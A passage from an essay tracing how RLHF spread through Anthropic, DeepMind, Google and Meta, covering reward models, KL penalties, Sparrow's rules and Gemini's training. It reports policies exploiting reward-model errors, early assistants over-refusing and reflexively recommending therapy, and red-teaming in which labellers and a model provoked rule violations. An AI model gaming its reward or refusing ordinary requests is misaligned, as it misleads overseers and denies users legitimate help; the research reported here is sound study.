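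| Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Context-distilled model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| The same model, with an early reward model picking the best of several replies (usually 16) | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Models already trained with RLHF | 22,000 | None |

Anthropic managed its crowdworkers differently from OpenAI. It mostly let them decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. It recruited people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and others through Upwork, and chose whom to keep mainly by spot-checking how well they wrote and how varied their conversations were. The team guessed that good writers would be good judges, and that variety would make up for lighter checking.

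The crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time, compared with 77% for labellers and researchers on OpenAI's 2020 summaries. The tasks were different, so the gap doesn't reflect labelling quality alone, but Bai and colleagues called their own agreement rate poor. They had told crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful", but the crowdworkers still often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work, even though broken links are very easy to check.

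The reward models, which Anthropic calls preference models, had some of the same weakness. The largest scored the better reply higher in 86% of a set of test cases that Anthropic's researchers had written. In all three cases where it was confidently wrong, it scored a fluent but misleading reply above an honest admission of ignorance. In one, the user asked how American presidential elections work, and the model scored an answer with invented details about the number of electors far above a reply that admitted not knowing.

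### Reinforcement learning without example answers

Anthropic did not ask labellers to write example answers for its model to imitate. It started reinforcement learning from the context-distilled model, so the 14 conversations served the same purpose as the about 13,000 training prompts with example answers used for InstructGPT. Bai and colleagues thought the only essential steps were collecting feedback, training a reward model and running RLHF.

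Anthropic's researchers needed a lot of prompts for the policy to answer, so they had a large language model write most of them. They showed the model about ten good questions from people and asked for more. They added the resulting 369,000 prompts to 137,000 from the first two batches of conversations. The policy learned about as quickly from either kind.

The Anthropic team used PPO and a KL penalty, as OpenAI had, but set the penalty's strength β to 0.001, a twentieth of InstructGPT's value. The KL divergence usually stayed below 100, so the penalty usually subtracted less than 0.1 points from the reward. A 0.1-point advantage raises the predicted chance that a person prefers an answer from 50% to only 52.5%. The team suspected that the penalty had no effect.

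Because the penalty was so weak, they needed another way to detect when the policy was exploiting errors in the reward model. They split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. The policy trained on scores from one, and the other served as an independent check. The two models' scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the model used in training gave higher scores, a sign that the policy had begun to exploit its errors. With larger reward models, this gap appeared later. The check can miss some errors because two models trained on the same crowdworkers' choices may share them.

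### A regular relation between reward and drift

The team also noticed that for much of training, the gain in reward was roughly proportional to the square root of the policy's KL divergence from the starting model. Doubling the gain therefore required about four times the KL divergence.

There is a simple argument for why this might happen. Suppose training changes the starting model π₀ slightly, to π = π₀(1 + εh), where h describes which answers become more or less likely and ε is the size of the change. Taking averages over the starting model's answers,

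reward gain ≈ ε × average of (h × r)

KL ≈ ½ε² × average of h².

A small step of size ε in the right direction raises the reward in proportion to ε, because the starting model was never optimised for it. The KL divergence grows in proportion to ε², because it is zero at the start and can't go below zero. The gain in reward is therefore proportional to √KL.

Strictly, the argument covers only very small changes, so it's surprising that the relation held for as long as it did. Bai and colleagues found a similar pattern in OpenAI's 2020 results for a much simpler method, in which the model writes many summaries and a reward model picks the best. They conjectured that RLHF in this range mostly makes a model's existing good answers more frequent and doesn't teach it new skills. The lines for models of different sizes were roughly parallel, so a developer might be able to train a small model and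 use it to predict how much reward a large one would gain.

### New models every week

Reward models were least reliable on very good answers because they had been trained on few of them. So, roughly once a week for about five weeks, Anthropic had crowdworkers compare answers from its best policies, added the new comparisons to the old ones, trained new reward models from scratch and used them to train new policies. RLHF tends to make a model's answers less varied, so the team ran several versions at once to keep some variety in the data.

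Telling good answers apart got harder. The final reward model correctly predicted crowdworkers' choices 74% of the time on the first batch of comparisons, 70% on the second and 67% on the third.

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models, but those models had also had more data and better training settings. To separate the causes, the team trained two policies with otherwise identical settings, one using 44,000 comparisons from the first batch and the other using the same number split equally among the three batches. Crowdworkers preferred the second policy. The newer comparisons were therefore more useful than the older ones, though the crowdworkers may also have become better judges as the project went on.

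Bai and colleagues called this "iterated online" training and listed it among the differences from InstructGPT. OpenAI had done something similar in its 2019 and 2020 projects. Anthropic's contribution was to do it weekly for an open-ended assistant and to measure experimentally how much it helped.

### An assistant that kept recommending therapy

The two goals conflicted. A reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons did much worse than chance at predicting the harmlessness ones, and vice versa, because the most helpful reply to someone planning a bank robbery, for example, is usually the most harmful one. A reward model trained on both kinds could learn to tell the situations apart, and larger ones did this better. When the team made harmlessness comparisons count ten times as much in training, the smallest reward model lost 7.4% of its accuracy on helpfulness, while the largest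 lost 1.5%.

The policies had more trouble. Early in the project, many gave the same exaggerated response to anything slightly sensitive, such as advising users to seek professional help whenever they expressed any displeasure. A policy can score very well on harmlessness by learning to recognise risky requests and replying "I can't answer that". Being helpful is much harder to learn, so the early policies had gone too far on harmlessness while they still had a lot to learn about helpfulness.

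Crowdworkers had been picking the *worse* reply at every turn, so more harmlessness data of the same kind wouldn't have solved this problem. After the first exchange, the conversation had gone in a bad direction, and the data contained almost no examples of a skilful response to a harmful request. The team wanted the model to act as a "hostage negotiator", who explains what is wrong with a request and perhaps talks the person out of it, but the model mostly learned what to avoid. They partly fixed the problem by using more helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning, and advised other developers to have crowdworkers pick the better reply instead.

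Anthropic paid professional writers to write ideal replies, and crowdworkers preferred the final assistant's reply to the writer's about 56% of the time. Bai and colleagues warned against reading much into this result, because many of the writers' questions were easy. When they tried harder questions themselves, one of the model's answers was that five is greater than seven. After they objected, it generated a muddled reply that ended by calling five the smaller number.

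### How it differed from InstructGPT

The InstructGPT paper appeared about a month before Anthropic's. Bai and colleagues thought the main difference between the two systems was that InstructGPT had no harmlessness training.

| | InstructGPT | Anthropic's assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest policy | 175 billion parameters | 52 billion |
| Reward model for the largest policy | 6 billion parameters | 52 billion |
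| Start of reinforcement learning | A model trained on example answers | A context-distilled model |
| Harmlessness training | Left for later work | A separate set of comparisons |
| Protection for existing skills | Original training text mixed in | None |
| Prompts for reinforcement learning | Customers' requests | Crowdworkers' messages and prompts written by a model |

OpenAI and Anthropic also disagreed about whether RLHF makes a model less capable. OpenAI found losses even in its largest models and mixed in the original training text to recover the lost performance. Anthropic found losses only in its smaller models. Its 13- and 52-billion-parameter models improved on most standard tests when given no worked examples, and did about as well as before when given some. RLHF also made large models that Anthropic had already trained on Python code better at programming, although putting a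 few examples in the prompt worked slightly better.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of tests. InstructGPT's largest losses were in answering questions about a passage and in translation, and Anthropic's main results don't include the tests OpenAI used to measure those losses. But both teams used HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose a sensible continuation. Without the original training text mixed in, OpenAI's largest model got worse at it, while Anthropic's improved. Most of OpenAI's loss came from training the model to imitate example answers, before reinforcement learning began. Anthropic skipped that stage, which may explain part of the difference, but nobody ran the experiment that would settle it. Anthropic's result is therefore good evidence that RLHF doesn't have to harm a large model, but weaker evidence that it usually doesn't.

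### What came with the founders

In their list of limitations, Bai and colleagues write that they lacked "much experience applying RL techniques to large generative models". They add that experienced practitioners know many tricks for keeping training stable, which the team would have to find by experiment. They stopped some runs early because training had become unstable, left a 3-billion-parameter model out of the programming experiments because they couldn't get it to train reliably, and did only a rudimentary search for good settings.

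This admission is striking because Amodei and Brown co-wrote the paper. Scale may partly explain it, since Anthropic's model was nearly 70 times larger than the one in OpenAI's 2019 paper, and hardly anyone outside OpenAI had tried RLHF on a model that big. But Amodei had also co-written the 2020 paper, and if he or Brown had brought a full working knowledge of OpenAI's training system, the team would probably have had less to learn by trial and error.

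Anthropic's technical choices suggest that much of its method came from publications. Bai and colleagues write that they followed the approach of the 2020 summarisation paper. They used the reward model's raw score as the reward, saying there was "no good reason" to do so except that earlier work, such as the summarisation paper, had done it. Such an arbitrary choice is good evidence of influence. Both Anthropic projects also trained reward models on the summary comparisons that OpenAI had released. But Anthropic wrote its own version of PPO, used a much weaker penalty and dropped the example answers, and none of these choices looks copied from OpenAI's system.

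The founders' main contribution was probably the decision to work on human feedback at all. Anthropic assigned a large part of its small research staff to it in 2021, before InstructGPT and ChatGPT had shown that it could make a successful product. Amodei had backed the approach since 2017, when he persuaded Christiano to use real people in the first experiments. The founders brought that direction and conviction to Anthropic, while its staff relearned part of the engineering from papers and their own failures.

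Anthropic in turn released its helpfulness comparisons, which other developers went on to use.

### AI feedback and the current Claude models

In December 2022 Anthropic replaced the human harmlessness labels with a method it called Constitutional AI. A model first criticised and rewrote its own answers to harmful requests according to a short list of principles, the constitution, and was then trained on the rewritten answers. Next, a model compared pairs of answers and chose the less harmful one according to the same principles. Anthropic combined these AI-made comparisons with human comparisons for helpfulness, trained a reward model on both and ran reinforcement learning as before. People now influenced harmlessness mainly through the principles. The resulting assistant was less evasive and more likely to explain its objections, which was roughly what the team had wanted.

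Anthropic now publishes much less about its training. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, describes post-training in one sentence, as an effort to make the model behave in line with the values in Claude's constitution. The constitution shares its name with the 2022 list of principles, but the sentence doesn't explain how training uses it. A separate paragraph covers paid workers, who help improve Anthropic's models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", but neither passage mentions RLHF.

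"Preference selection" almost certainly means choosing between outputs, so people were still comparing answers for Anthropic in 2026. Since the card lists safety evaluation separately, at least some of those choices are probably used in training. It is less clear whether Anthropic still uses them to train a reward model, as it did in 2022, or how many comparisons come from people and how many from AI systems.

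Anthropic announced newer models on 9 November in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Mowshowitz, who has covered many earlier system cards, reviewed the one for these models in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) and found no meaningful differences in the summary of training.

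## DeepMind's Sparrow and Google's Gemini, 2019 to 2026

DeepMind had RLHF from the beginning, because three of the 2017 paper's six authors worked there. In September 2022 it announced Sparrow, a chatbot it had trained with the method. But none of those three co-wrote the Sparrow paper, and one of them, Jan Leike, had left for OpenAI more than a year earlier. Sparrow had a more direct link to earlier work on text through Geoffrey Irving, one of its three supervisors, who had started OpenAI's language-model team.

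Google, then DeepMind's sister company, was building its own chatbot, LaMDA, with simpler methods. In 2023 it merged its main AI research group with DeepMind, and the combined organisation used RLHF to train the Gemini models.

### What Irving brought from OpenAI

Irving moved to DeepMind after OpenAI's 2019 paper and before Leike left DeepMind, so the lab continued to have someone who had worked on the method. Irving already knew some of his new colleagues because he had written the 2018 Atari follow-up with Leike and others at DeepMind while he was at OpenAI.

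Irving had already worked on language at OpenAI. He told Filan (2022), in *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, that he, Christiano and Amodei had turned to it because their ideas for safe AI involved people and machines talking problems through, and they could no longer test those ideas with thought experiments and toy models. At DeepMind he continued in the same direction, first scaling up language models and then tuning them. He is the last-named author of the paper on Gopher, the 280-billion-parameter model that DeepMind described in December 2021. He led DeepMind's Scalable Alignment Team, whose work included the safety of large language models, according to LawZero's biography, *Geoffrey Irving*.

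Irving's long-term aim was still debate between AI systems. Every line of argument in a debate has to end in something the human judge can check, and the facts everyone already knows are too few for that. He had also changed his mind about summaries. OpenAI had chosen to work on them partly because a labeller should be able to judge a summary from the article alone. He came to think that the best summaries use outside knowledge, for instance to explain jargon or convert a price into another currency. Both problems required a model that could look things up and show the labeller what it had found.

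The result was GopherCite, which Menick, Trebacz and colleagues built on top of Gopher and described in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022). Irving helped design the training scheme and supervised the project with Nat McAleese. Six other people developed the reinforcement learning infrastructure, and none of them had co-written OpenAI's papers on RLHF. Anthropic had divided the work in a similar way. DeepMind's team also used its code to train one language model to provoke bad answers from another, rewarding it when it succeeded. Irving told Filan that this needed only a little tuning.

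The technical details give little evidence of who brought which methods to DeepMind. Menick and colleagues write that their approach follows the 2017 paper and OpenAI's papers of 2019 and 2020. They used advantage actor-critic for the reinforcement learning step, as the 2017 team had for Atari, rather than OpenAI's PPO. But DeepMind researchers had introduced that family of algorithms in 2016, so it was an obvious choice there with or without the Atari work. Menick and colleagues credit their KL penalty to several papers, including OpenAI's 2019 paper, both papers by Natasha Jaques's group and one from DeepMind itself, so they could have added it without Irving.

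To check that GopherCite's quotations were worth having, the team tested always using the first sentence of the relevant Wikipedia page as evidence. This small choice looks like a lesson from OpenAI's 2019 project, in which labellers had preferred the first three sentences of an article to the model's summary. The team cites the 2019 paper, which Irving co-wrote, to show how well such simple rules can do.

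### Quotations that a labeller can check

GopherCite gives a short answer followed by a quotation from a web page, and labellers judge whether the quotation supports the answer. For example, when asked what kind of dog Scooby-Doo is, it answers that he is a Great Dane and quotes a description of the cartoon. If they saw only an answer about how long George Washington lived, most labellers would have to look it up or guess whether it was right.

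The system sends the user's question to Google Search and gives the language model long extracts from the results. The model writes its answer and a supporting quotation in a fixed format. As the model writes the quotation, the software allows only words that continue an exact passage from the source, so the model can't invent one.

The team needed examples in this format to start from. The researchers showed Gopher a few and had it produce tens of thousands more, instead of paying people to write them. Contractors picked out about 5,000 good ones. The researchers trained the model on these for only 60 steps, to keep it as close as possible to the original Gopher.

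For each comparison, a labeller saw two answers to a question and judged three things:

- whether each answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply to the question
- whether the quotation was enough to convince the labeller that the whole answer was true
- which answer was better.

Only labellers who agreed with the researchers on at least 85% of a set of test comparisons could supply training data. They produced about 33,000 comparisons. The reward model had 7 billion parameters, a fortieth of the policy's size, and learned to predict which answer labellers preferred and whether an answer was supported and plausible. Its input included the quotation but not the rest of the web page, because the labellers hadn't seen the rest either.

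DeepMind applied the KL penalty slightly differently from OpenAI, which subtracts it from the reward. GopherCite's training minimises

loss = (1 − α) × (reinforcement learning loss) + α × KL,

where α is between 0 and 1. Dividing by 1 − α shows that the ratio α/(1 − α) plays roughly the role of OpenAI's β. At α = 0.1 it is about 0.11. The team lowered α to get more reward at the cost of less varied answers.

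They collected judgements and retrained six times, four times on questions with short answers and twice on questions that need an explanation. In Irving's experience, each extra round with the labellers improves the data. He also thinks writing good instructions for them is a research task in itself.

### The best of 64 answers

A reward model can also improve answers without reinforcement learning, by picking the best of many, a method called reranking. Menick and colleagues tested reinforcement learning and reranking, separately and together. The table shows the share of answers that labellers found both supported and plausible.

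| | Short factual questions | Questions needing an explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation, first answer | 50% | 36% |
| Reinforcement learning, first answer | 61% | 46% |
| Imitation, best of 64 | 80% | 58% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 64 (16 for explanations) | 75% | 67% |

For comparison, labellers approved 84% of the human-written answers to the short questions. Reinforcement learning clearly helped when the system wrote only one answer, but its benefit with reranking is uncertain. On short questions the imitation model scored higher, though the test had only 115 questions and the gap is within the margin of error. OpenAI's WebGPT team had seen the same thing. Reinforcement learning makes a model's answers more alike, so picking the best of 64 helps less.

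The system could also answer "I don't know" whenever the reward model's best score was too low. When it attempted only 70% of the questions this way, the share of good answers rose to about 90% on short questions and 80% on explanations.

But a quotation can support a false answer. GopherCite answered that drinking Red Bull gives you wings, and quoted the company's slogan. It answered that firemen burn houses containing controversial books, and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to prompt such mistakes, labellers found 59% of its answers supported and plausible, but only 22% both true and informative. Requiring a quotation contributes to the problem. Hardly anyone writes a web page stating that Red Bull doesn't give you wings, so a model that must quote something has no source for the true answer.

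### Rules for a conversation

DeepMind announced Sparrow on 22 September 2022 in *Building safer dialogue agents*. The technical paper, *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese et al., 2022), has 34 authors, including eight of GopherCite's eleven, and its acknowledgements include the other three. Sparrow extends GopherCite's use of quotations to conversations with follow-up questions and adds a set of rules.

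DeepMind built Sparrow from Chinchilla, its language model with 70 billion parameters, starting with a hand-written prompt that showed the model how to behave in a conversation. The team wanted Sparrow to be helpful, correct and harmless. They took this goal from Amanda Askell and colleagues at Anthropic but replaced "honest" with "correct", because they couldn't determine with their methods whether a model believed its own statements.

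They then broke the goal into 23 short rules. For example, Sparrow should not make threatening statements, use stereotypes, offer financial advice, or claim to have feelings or religious beliefs. The untuned model seldom said anything harmful unless someone provoked it, so the researchers couldn't just write rules against its usual failures. They drew on published research about harmful language and consulted a lawyer at DeepMind about the rules on professional advice. They didn't claim the list was complete, and thought many more people would need to have a say in the rules for a real product.

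In one of their two tasks, labellers read an unfinished conversation and picked the best of several possible next messages. The model wrote these options whether the next turn was its own or the user's.

In the other task, called adversarial probing, a labeller saw one rule, tried to get Sparrow to break it, and then recorded whether it had. The researchers let labellers skip rules they found upsetting and limited how much data they collected on sensitive subjects.

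Anthropic had also asked people to provoke its assistant, but let them decide what counted as harmful. To find out whether specific rules were better, Glaese and colleagues collected 1,078 conversations. In half of them the labeller tried to make the model break a specific rule, and in the other half the labeller tried to make it say anything harmful, with the rules listed as examples.

Specific rules worked better than a general notion of harm in three ways. Labellers who were given a rule were more likely to get the model to break it, particularly if it was a rule few people would think of, such as the one against financial advice. Labellers also agreed more when judging specific rules than when judging harm in general, scoring 0.53 compared with 0.37 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A model trained to judge conversations against each rule was also better at spotting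 violations than one trained to detect harm in general. Given one conversation that broke a rule and one that didn't, the rule-based model ranked them correctly 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the general one. With half the training data, the figures were 81% and 69%.

The general question was still useful, because it turned up at least 19 conversations with kinds of harm that no rule covered.

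### Separate models for preference and rule-breaking

Anthropic had trained a single reward model for both helpfulness and harmlessness. DeepMind trained separate models for its two kinds of judgement.

The preference model scores replies the same way OpenAI's reward models do. The team added a random reply from another conversation to each comparison so that the model would learn to give lower scores to off-topic answers.

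The rule model takes a conversation and one rule as input and estimates the probability that Sparrow broke that rule. Because the input includes the rule's text, one model can handle all the rules, and developers can change how much each rule counts without collecting new data.

When a user asks something, Sparrow writes eight candidate replies. It writes four directly. It also writes two search queries, takes two results from each and writes one reply based on each result. The system then picks the reply with the highest combined score:

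score = σ(p − p̄) × (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ)^(1/n).

Here p is the reply's preference score, p̄ is the average preference score, and each of the n values of f is the estimated probability that Sparrow followed a particular rule. The first part is the Bradley-Terry probability that a labeller would prefer this reply to an average one. The second part is the geometric mean of the rule probabilities.

The formula is lenient toward a single violation because it takes a mean over many rules. Suppose a reply scores one point above average, almost certainly keeps 22 rules (f = 0.99 for each) and probably breaks the last (f = 0.1). The geometric mean is still 0.90, so the reply scores 0.73 × 0.90, or 0.66. It beats an average reply that almost certainly keeps every rule, which scores 0.50 × 0.99, or about 0.50.

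Sparrow decides whether to show evidence by choosing among candidate replies, half of which include a quotation. Labellers had compared replies with and without evidence, so the preference model had learned that a question about the radius of the Earth needs a source and "How are you?" doesn't. Sparrow's choice matched the labellers' judgment of whether a reply needed evidence about 90% of the time. In about half of the cases where labellers had wanted evidence and Sparrow gave none, they decided after reading the reply that it didn't need any.

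### Sparrow talks to itself

The team used both reranking, which requires extra computing power every time someone uses the system, and reinforcement learning, which requires a lot during training but no extra afterwards.

Before using reinforcement learning, DeepMind trained Chinchilla to imitate replies that labellers had preferred and that broke no rules. The model had generated these replies, so DeepMind, like Anthropic, didn't need labellers to write example answers.

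In the reinforcement learning stage, Sparrow continued conversations that began with a question from a public dataset, a hostile question written by Chinchilla, or a real conversation with a labeller, cut off at a random point. Sparrow played the user and the assistant in turn, and its messages became the start of later exercises, up to a limit of 12 messages. Anthropic's policy had only written the next reply to an existing conversation.

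The reward was the preference score plus the average rule score, after rescaling to make the two comparable, with small adjustments for valid format and brevity. Training also included a KL penalty.

Training needed five versions of a 70-billion-parameter model in memory at once, including the policy, the reward models and the original model for the KL penalty. To make them fit, the team trained only the top 16 of Chinchilla's 80 layers and shared the other 64 across all five versions.

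Glaese and colleagues also tested what each part of the training contributed. Training on the preference model alone made labellers like the replies much more, but also made the model break more rules. Adding the rule model reduced the violations, and so did adding hostile conversations to the training data. Combining the two worked best, and labellers still clearly preferred the result to the untuned model.

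### What labellers could and couldn't get it to do

When Sparrow gave evidence for a factual answer, labellers judged the answer plausible and supported 78% of the time. The figure for the untuned model was 61% when it always searched. Labellers who tried to make Sparrow break a rule succeeded in 8% of conversations.

Training reduced violations of some rules, but not of the rules against stereotypes, insults, subtle slights, and medical and legal advice. The team suggested several reasons. Sparrow could often find a web page that supported the bad answer, because nothing stopped it from quoting internet forums. To protect the labellers, the researchers had also collected less data on these rules. Many of the people who chose the best replies had never done the rule task, so they may have rewarded violations without noticing.

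GopherCite had shown that answers supported by evidence aren't always correct, so some of the Sparrow paper's authors checked the facts in 100 ordinary conversations. They judged about 80% of Sparrow's factual replies true or mostly true, but added that it was not hard to find questions it got wrong.

Even the authors found some replies hard to judge. In one conversation a user asked for help finding a boyfriend, and then for someone kind and caring like Sparrow. Sparrow replied that it couldn't feel love and was "clearly not a male". One author thought it had wrongly assumed that the user was a woman. Another pointed out that it hadn't, and the first agreed that the conversation was good. Then someone else noticed that Sparrow should have said it had no gender. The paper uses this exchange to argue for Irving's larger project, in which AI systems would help people catch such details.

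In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving described a worse failure. DeepMind had trained Sparrow mostly on factual questions, where it avoided racist statements fairly well. The team then trained it on some poetry. It still behaved well on factual questions, but Irving said it was "very happy" to write horrible poems about racism. He told the story to explain a disagreement with Dario Amodei that goes back to their time at OpenAI. Amodei expected that a model trained on plenty of good behaviour would also behave well in new situations as it grew more capable. Irving was less confident of this. Sparrow was far less capable than current models, so it is now weak evidence on the question, but it shows that rules learned in one kind of text may not carry over to another.

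### Fewer broken rules and more bias

A labeller can spot a stereotype in a single reply, but some kinds of bias are visible only across many replies. A chatbot could obey the rule against stereotypes every time and still hardly ever mention women when asked about notable scientists. Because RLHF relies on judgements of single replies, Glaese and colleagues tested whether it affected this kind of bias.

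They used three sets of test questions in which one answer fits a stereotype and another goes against it. The bias score is 1 for a model that always follows the stereotype, −1 for one that always goes against it and 0 for an even balance.

| Test | Untuned model | After reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Winogender (which person a pronoun refers to) | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| BBQ, questions with too little information to answer | 0.05 | 0.10 |
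| Winobias, harder questions (which person a pronoun refers to) | About 0.36 | About 0.36 |

On BBQ, bias rose in 10 of 11 categories, with larger increases for age, disability and physical appearance. The right answer to these questions is "I don't know", and training had made the model less likely to give it. Its guesses tended to follow the stereotype. Labellers who like helpful answers may well have taught it to guess, though the experiment didn't test this.

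OpenAI had also found that InstructGPT was no less biased than GPT-3. DeepMind's result is more worrying, because bias increased even though Sparrow's training included a rule against stereotypes. But the scores remained low on two of the tests.

DeepMind didn't release Sparrow as a product. In VentureBeat's *Why DeepMind isn't deploying its new AI chatbot*, Irving said it was a proof of concept and not ready for release. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about ten weeks after the Sparrow announcement.

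### LaMDA, Google's other chatbot

Google Research had described LaMDA in January 2022. Both DeepMind papers compare their systems with it, and the differences are considerable.

| | LaMDA | Sparrow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What labellers did | Scored single replies | Chose among replies, and judged whether a conversation broke a rule |
| Use of judgements on specific rules | Collected, but not used rule by rule | One model checked every rule separately |
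| Training after pretraining | Supervised | Supervised, then reinforcement learning |
| Final reply | Best-scoring of several | Best-scoring of eight |
| Evidence shown | A web address | A quoted passage |

LaMDA learned to write replies by imitating human examples, and it used classifiers trained on labellers' scores to choose among several candidates. It therefore used human judgements, and even written safety rules, but the judgements never became a reward for reinforcement learning.

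GopherCite's results suggest that this choice was defensible. On short questions, an imitation model with good reranking did about as well as one trained with reinforcement learning, though it was worse at explanations. But DeepMind's rankings came from comparisons, while LaMDA's scores may have suffered from the inconsistency that had made OpenAI give up numerical grades in 2019.

By 2022 DeepMind had known about RLHF for five years, and research supported by Google Brain had contributed the KL penalty. Yet Google's main chatbot project, LaMDA, didn't use RLHF. Having the method elsewhere in the same corporate group wasn't enough for it to spread to LaMDA, because someone on the project also had to want to use it.

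### Bard and the merger

ChatGPT's success put Google under pressure to release a chatbot. Google opened Bard to the public in March 2023, running on a smaller version of LaMDA. The LaMDA paper had come out more than a year earlier, and Google could have added reinforcement learning in the meantime, so the fact that Bard ran on LaMDA isn't enough to show that it launched without RLHF.

In April 2023 Google merged Google Brain, its main AI research group, with DeepMind to form Google DeepMind, led by DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis. He and Koray Kavukcuoglu, another senior figure there, had been research advisers on Sparrow. The merger brought most of Google's experience with RLHF and with large commercial models into one organisation, whose main project became Gemini.

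Meanwhile Google had moved Bard to a newer language model, PaLM 2. In *Gemini*, Anil, Borgeaud and colleagues (2023) compare the September 2023 version of Bard with its replacement, which used Gemini Pro. They asked people to judge pairs of answers and converted the verdicts to a scale from −1.5 to 1.5, where 0 means no preference. The replacement scored 0.19 on programming questions and between 0.10 and 0.17 in five languages other than English.

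In one example, a user asked for a credible-looking web page stating that the Earth is flat. Bard wrote it, including a paragraph about a wall of ice. The Gemini version objected and suggested checking the science or labelling the page as satire. Google had changed both the underlying model and its post-training, so neither the scores nor the example can show how much the new post-training contributed.

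### Gemini's first pipeline

Anil and colleagues describe training with the same three stages as InstructGPT's: imitation, a reward model and reinforcement learning. Google collected prompts from contractors, licensed sources and other models, and these prompts resembled real use. Experts wrote some of the example answers, and models wrote others, which people sometimes checked or revised. The feedback for the reward model included judgements of single answers as well as comparisons between answers.

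Google repeated the last two stages, using new judgements to correct the reward model as the policy improved. It found that the value of the feedback depended heavily on which prompts and answers people saw. Anthropic had collected new comparisons each week in response to the same problem.

Google reports one test that isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. It compared a version of Gemini Pro that could read images and was trained with RLHF to the same model trained by imitation alone. People preferred the RLHF version on questions about images, with a score of 0.22 on the scale from −1.5 to 1.5. This is a moderate improvement, larger than the difference between Bard and Gemini Pro on programming questions. The published results don't include the same test for ordinary text.

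For safety, Google listed about 20 kinds of harm and collected prompts likely to provoke them. The prompts came from policy experts, language models and automated attacks on earlier versions of the model. To create good example answers for the model to imitate, Google had a model revise its answers according to passages from Google's content policies, a method "loosely inspired" by Anthropic's Constitutional AI. People then compared answers to these prompts, and Google added the comparisons to the data for its general reward model.

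### Who trained Gemini

Gemini's contributor list is the best evidence of a link to Sparrow. Amelia Glaese, Sparrow's first-named author, led Gemini's work on human data. She had been one of Sparrow's two technical leads and helped design its rule model and its reinforcement learning. At least five other Sparrow authors contributed to Gemini, including Irving, Jonathan Uesato and Martin Chadwick, who had helped run GopherCite's and Sparrow's experiments with labellers. Katie Millican, who built GopherCite's tool for extracting text from web pages, co-led Gemini's work on data.

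Glaese was the only Sparrow author among the six people who led or co-led fine-tuning, instruction tuning, reinforcement learning techniques, human data and safety. Three of the others were David Silver, Ioannis Antonoglou and Julian Schrittwieser, who had worked on DeepMind's Go-playing systems. They were among the most experienced reinforcement learning researchers in the world and had little need to learn the algorithms from Sparrow's team. People from LaMDA also worked on Gemini, including LaMDA co-author Heng-Tze Cheng, who co-led research for the Gemini app.

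There is less evidence that Sparrow's particular method survived. Anil and colleagues cite Sparrow for their bias tests. They cite InstructGPT and two other papers for supervised fine-tuning, and Anthropic's 2022 paper for RLHF. The citations don't prove that Google learned the method from its competitors, since by 2023 these were standard references and Google employed people who had used RLHF for years. But Gemini's safety training also looks more like Anthropic's than Sparrow's. Google put its safety comparisons into the general reward model, whereas Sparrow had a separate model that checked each rule. The description of Gemini's training also doesn't include quotations from the web or labellers attacking one rule at a time, as Sparrow's did.

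Some of the people who worked on Sparrow went on to work on Gemini, at least one of them in a central role. Gemini also used Sparrow's basic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, but by then every leading laboratory did. The features that made Sparrow unusual can't be traced into the first Gemini models.

Later contributor lists are less informative. *Gemini 2.5* (Comanici, Bieber and colleagues, 2025) lists Kavukcuoglu and Doug Fritz, who had helped build Sparrow's interface for labellers, but it names so many people that readers can't infer anyone's job from the list. Several of Sparrow's authors had left for other laboratories by then.

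### Human and critic feedback

By 2025 Google had added a critic, a language model that grades answers against written criteria, to its safety training. Comanici and colleagues describe the method as reinforcement learning from human and critic feedback. The critic supplies part of the reward, and a reward model trained on human preferences supplies the rest.

The critic resembles Sparrow's rule model because both compare an answer with written rules. But Sparrow's model learned what counts as a violation from thousands of human judgments, while the critic relies on its instructions and its earlier training, which makes it closer to Constitutional AI. The critic is also much easier to change, because adding a rule takes a new sentence and no new labelling.

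Irving, who had since left DeepMind for the UK government's AI Security Institute, told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that he thought the leading developers had all been doing something like this since the first reasoning models in 2024. He believed they show a model the result of a task and ask it to judge, which extends training to tasks that can't be checked automatically. He couldn't be certain, because he hadn't been at one of the companies during that time. He expected such judgements to fail eventually on tasks that are hard enough. Debate, the project he had taken to DeepMind, was meant to help with those tasks, but he said that current models can argue for only a few turns before their accuracy collapses.

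## Meta's Llama 2 and the spread through data, code and labelling firms, 2019 to 2026

When OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind built their first chatbots with RLHF, each employed researchers who had written early papers on the method. Meta apparently employed none, but in July 2023 it released Llama 2-Chat, a family of chatbots trained with RLHF. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes the training in enough detail to compare it with the earlier systems choice by choice. This makes Llama 2 the best available test of whether a large laboratory could implement RLHF from published papers.

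### A team new to RLHF

The Llama 2 paper has 68 authors, none of whom co-wrote the 2017 paper, OpenAI's 2019 and 2020 papers on language models, the InstructGPT paper, Anthropic's first two papers on its assistant, or DeepMind's papers on GopherCite and Sparrow. Anthropic's acknowledgements had revealed its contacts with OpenAI, but Meta's acknowledgements don't mention any of these earlier authors.

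The closest thing to a link is Sharan Narang, one of six people listed under technical and management leadership. He had co-written two Google papers, one on PaLM, a pretrained model, and one on teaching models to follow instructions by imitation. Neither used RLHF, although Meta began its fine-tuning with public data from the second. One of the 68 could still have worked on RLHF without publishing.

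Thomas Scialom, the last-named author, led the project. He had worked in quantitative finance for about five years before doing a doctorate on generating text with reinforcement learning. He said in a podcast interview, Latent Space's *Training Llama 2, 3 & 4*, that OpenAI's original RLHF paper had inspired his academic work. Academics couldn't pay people to label outputs, so he had used a trained classifier instead.

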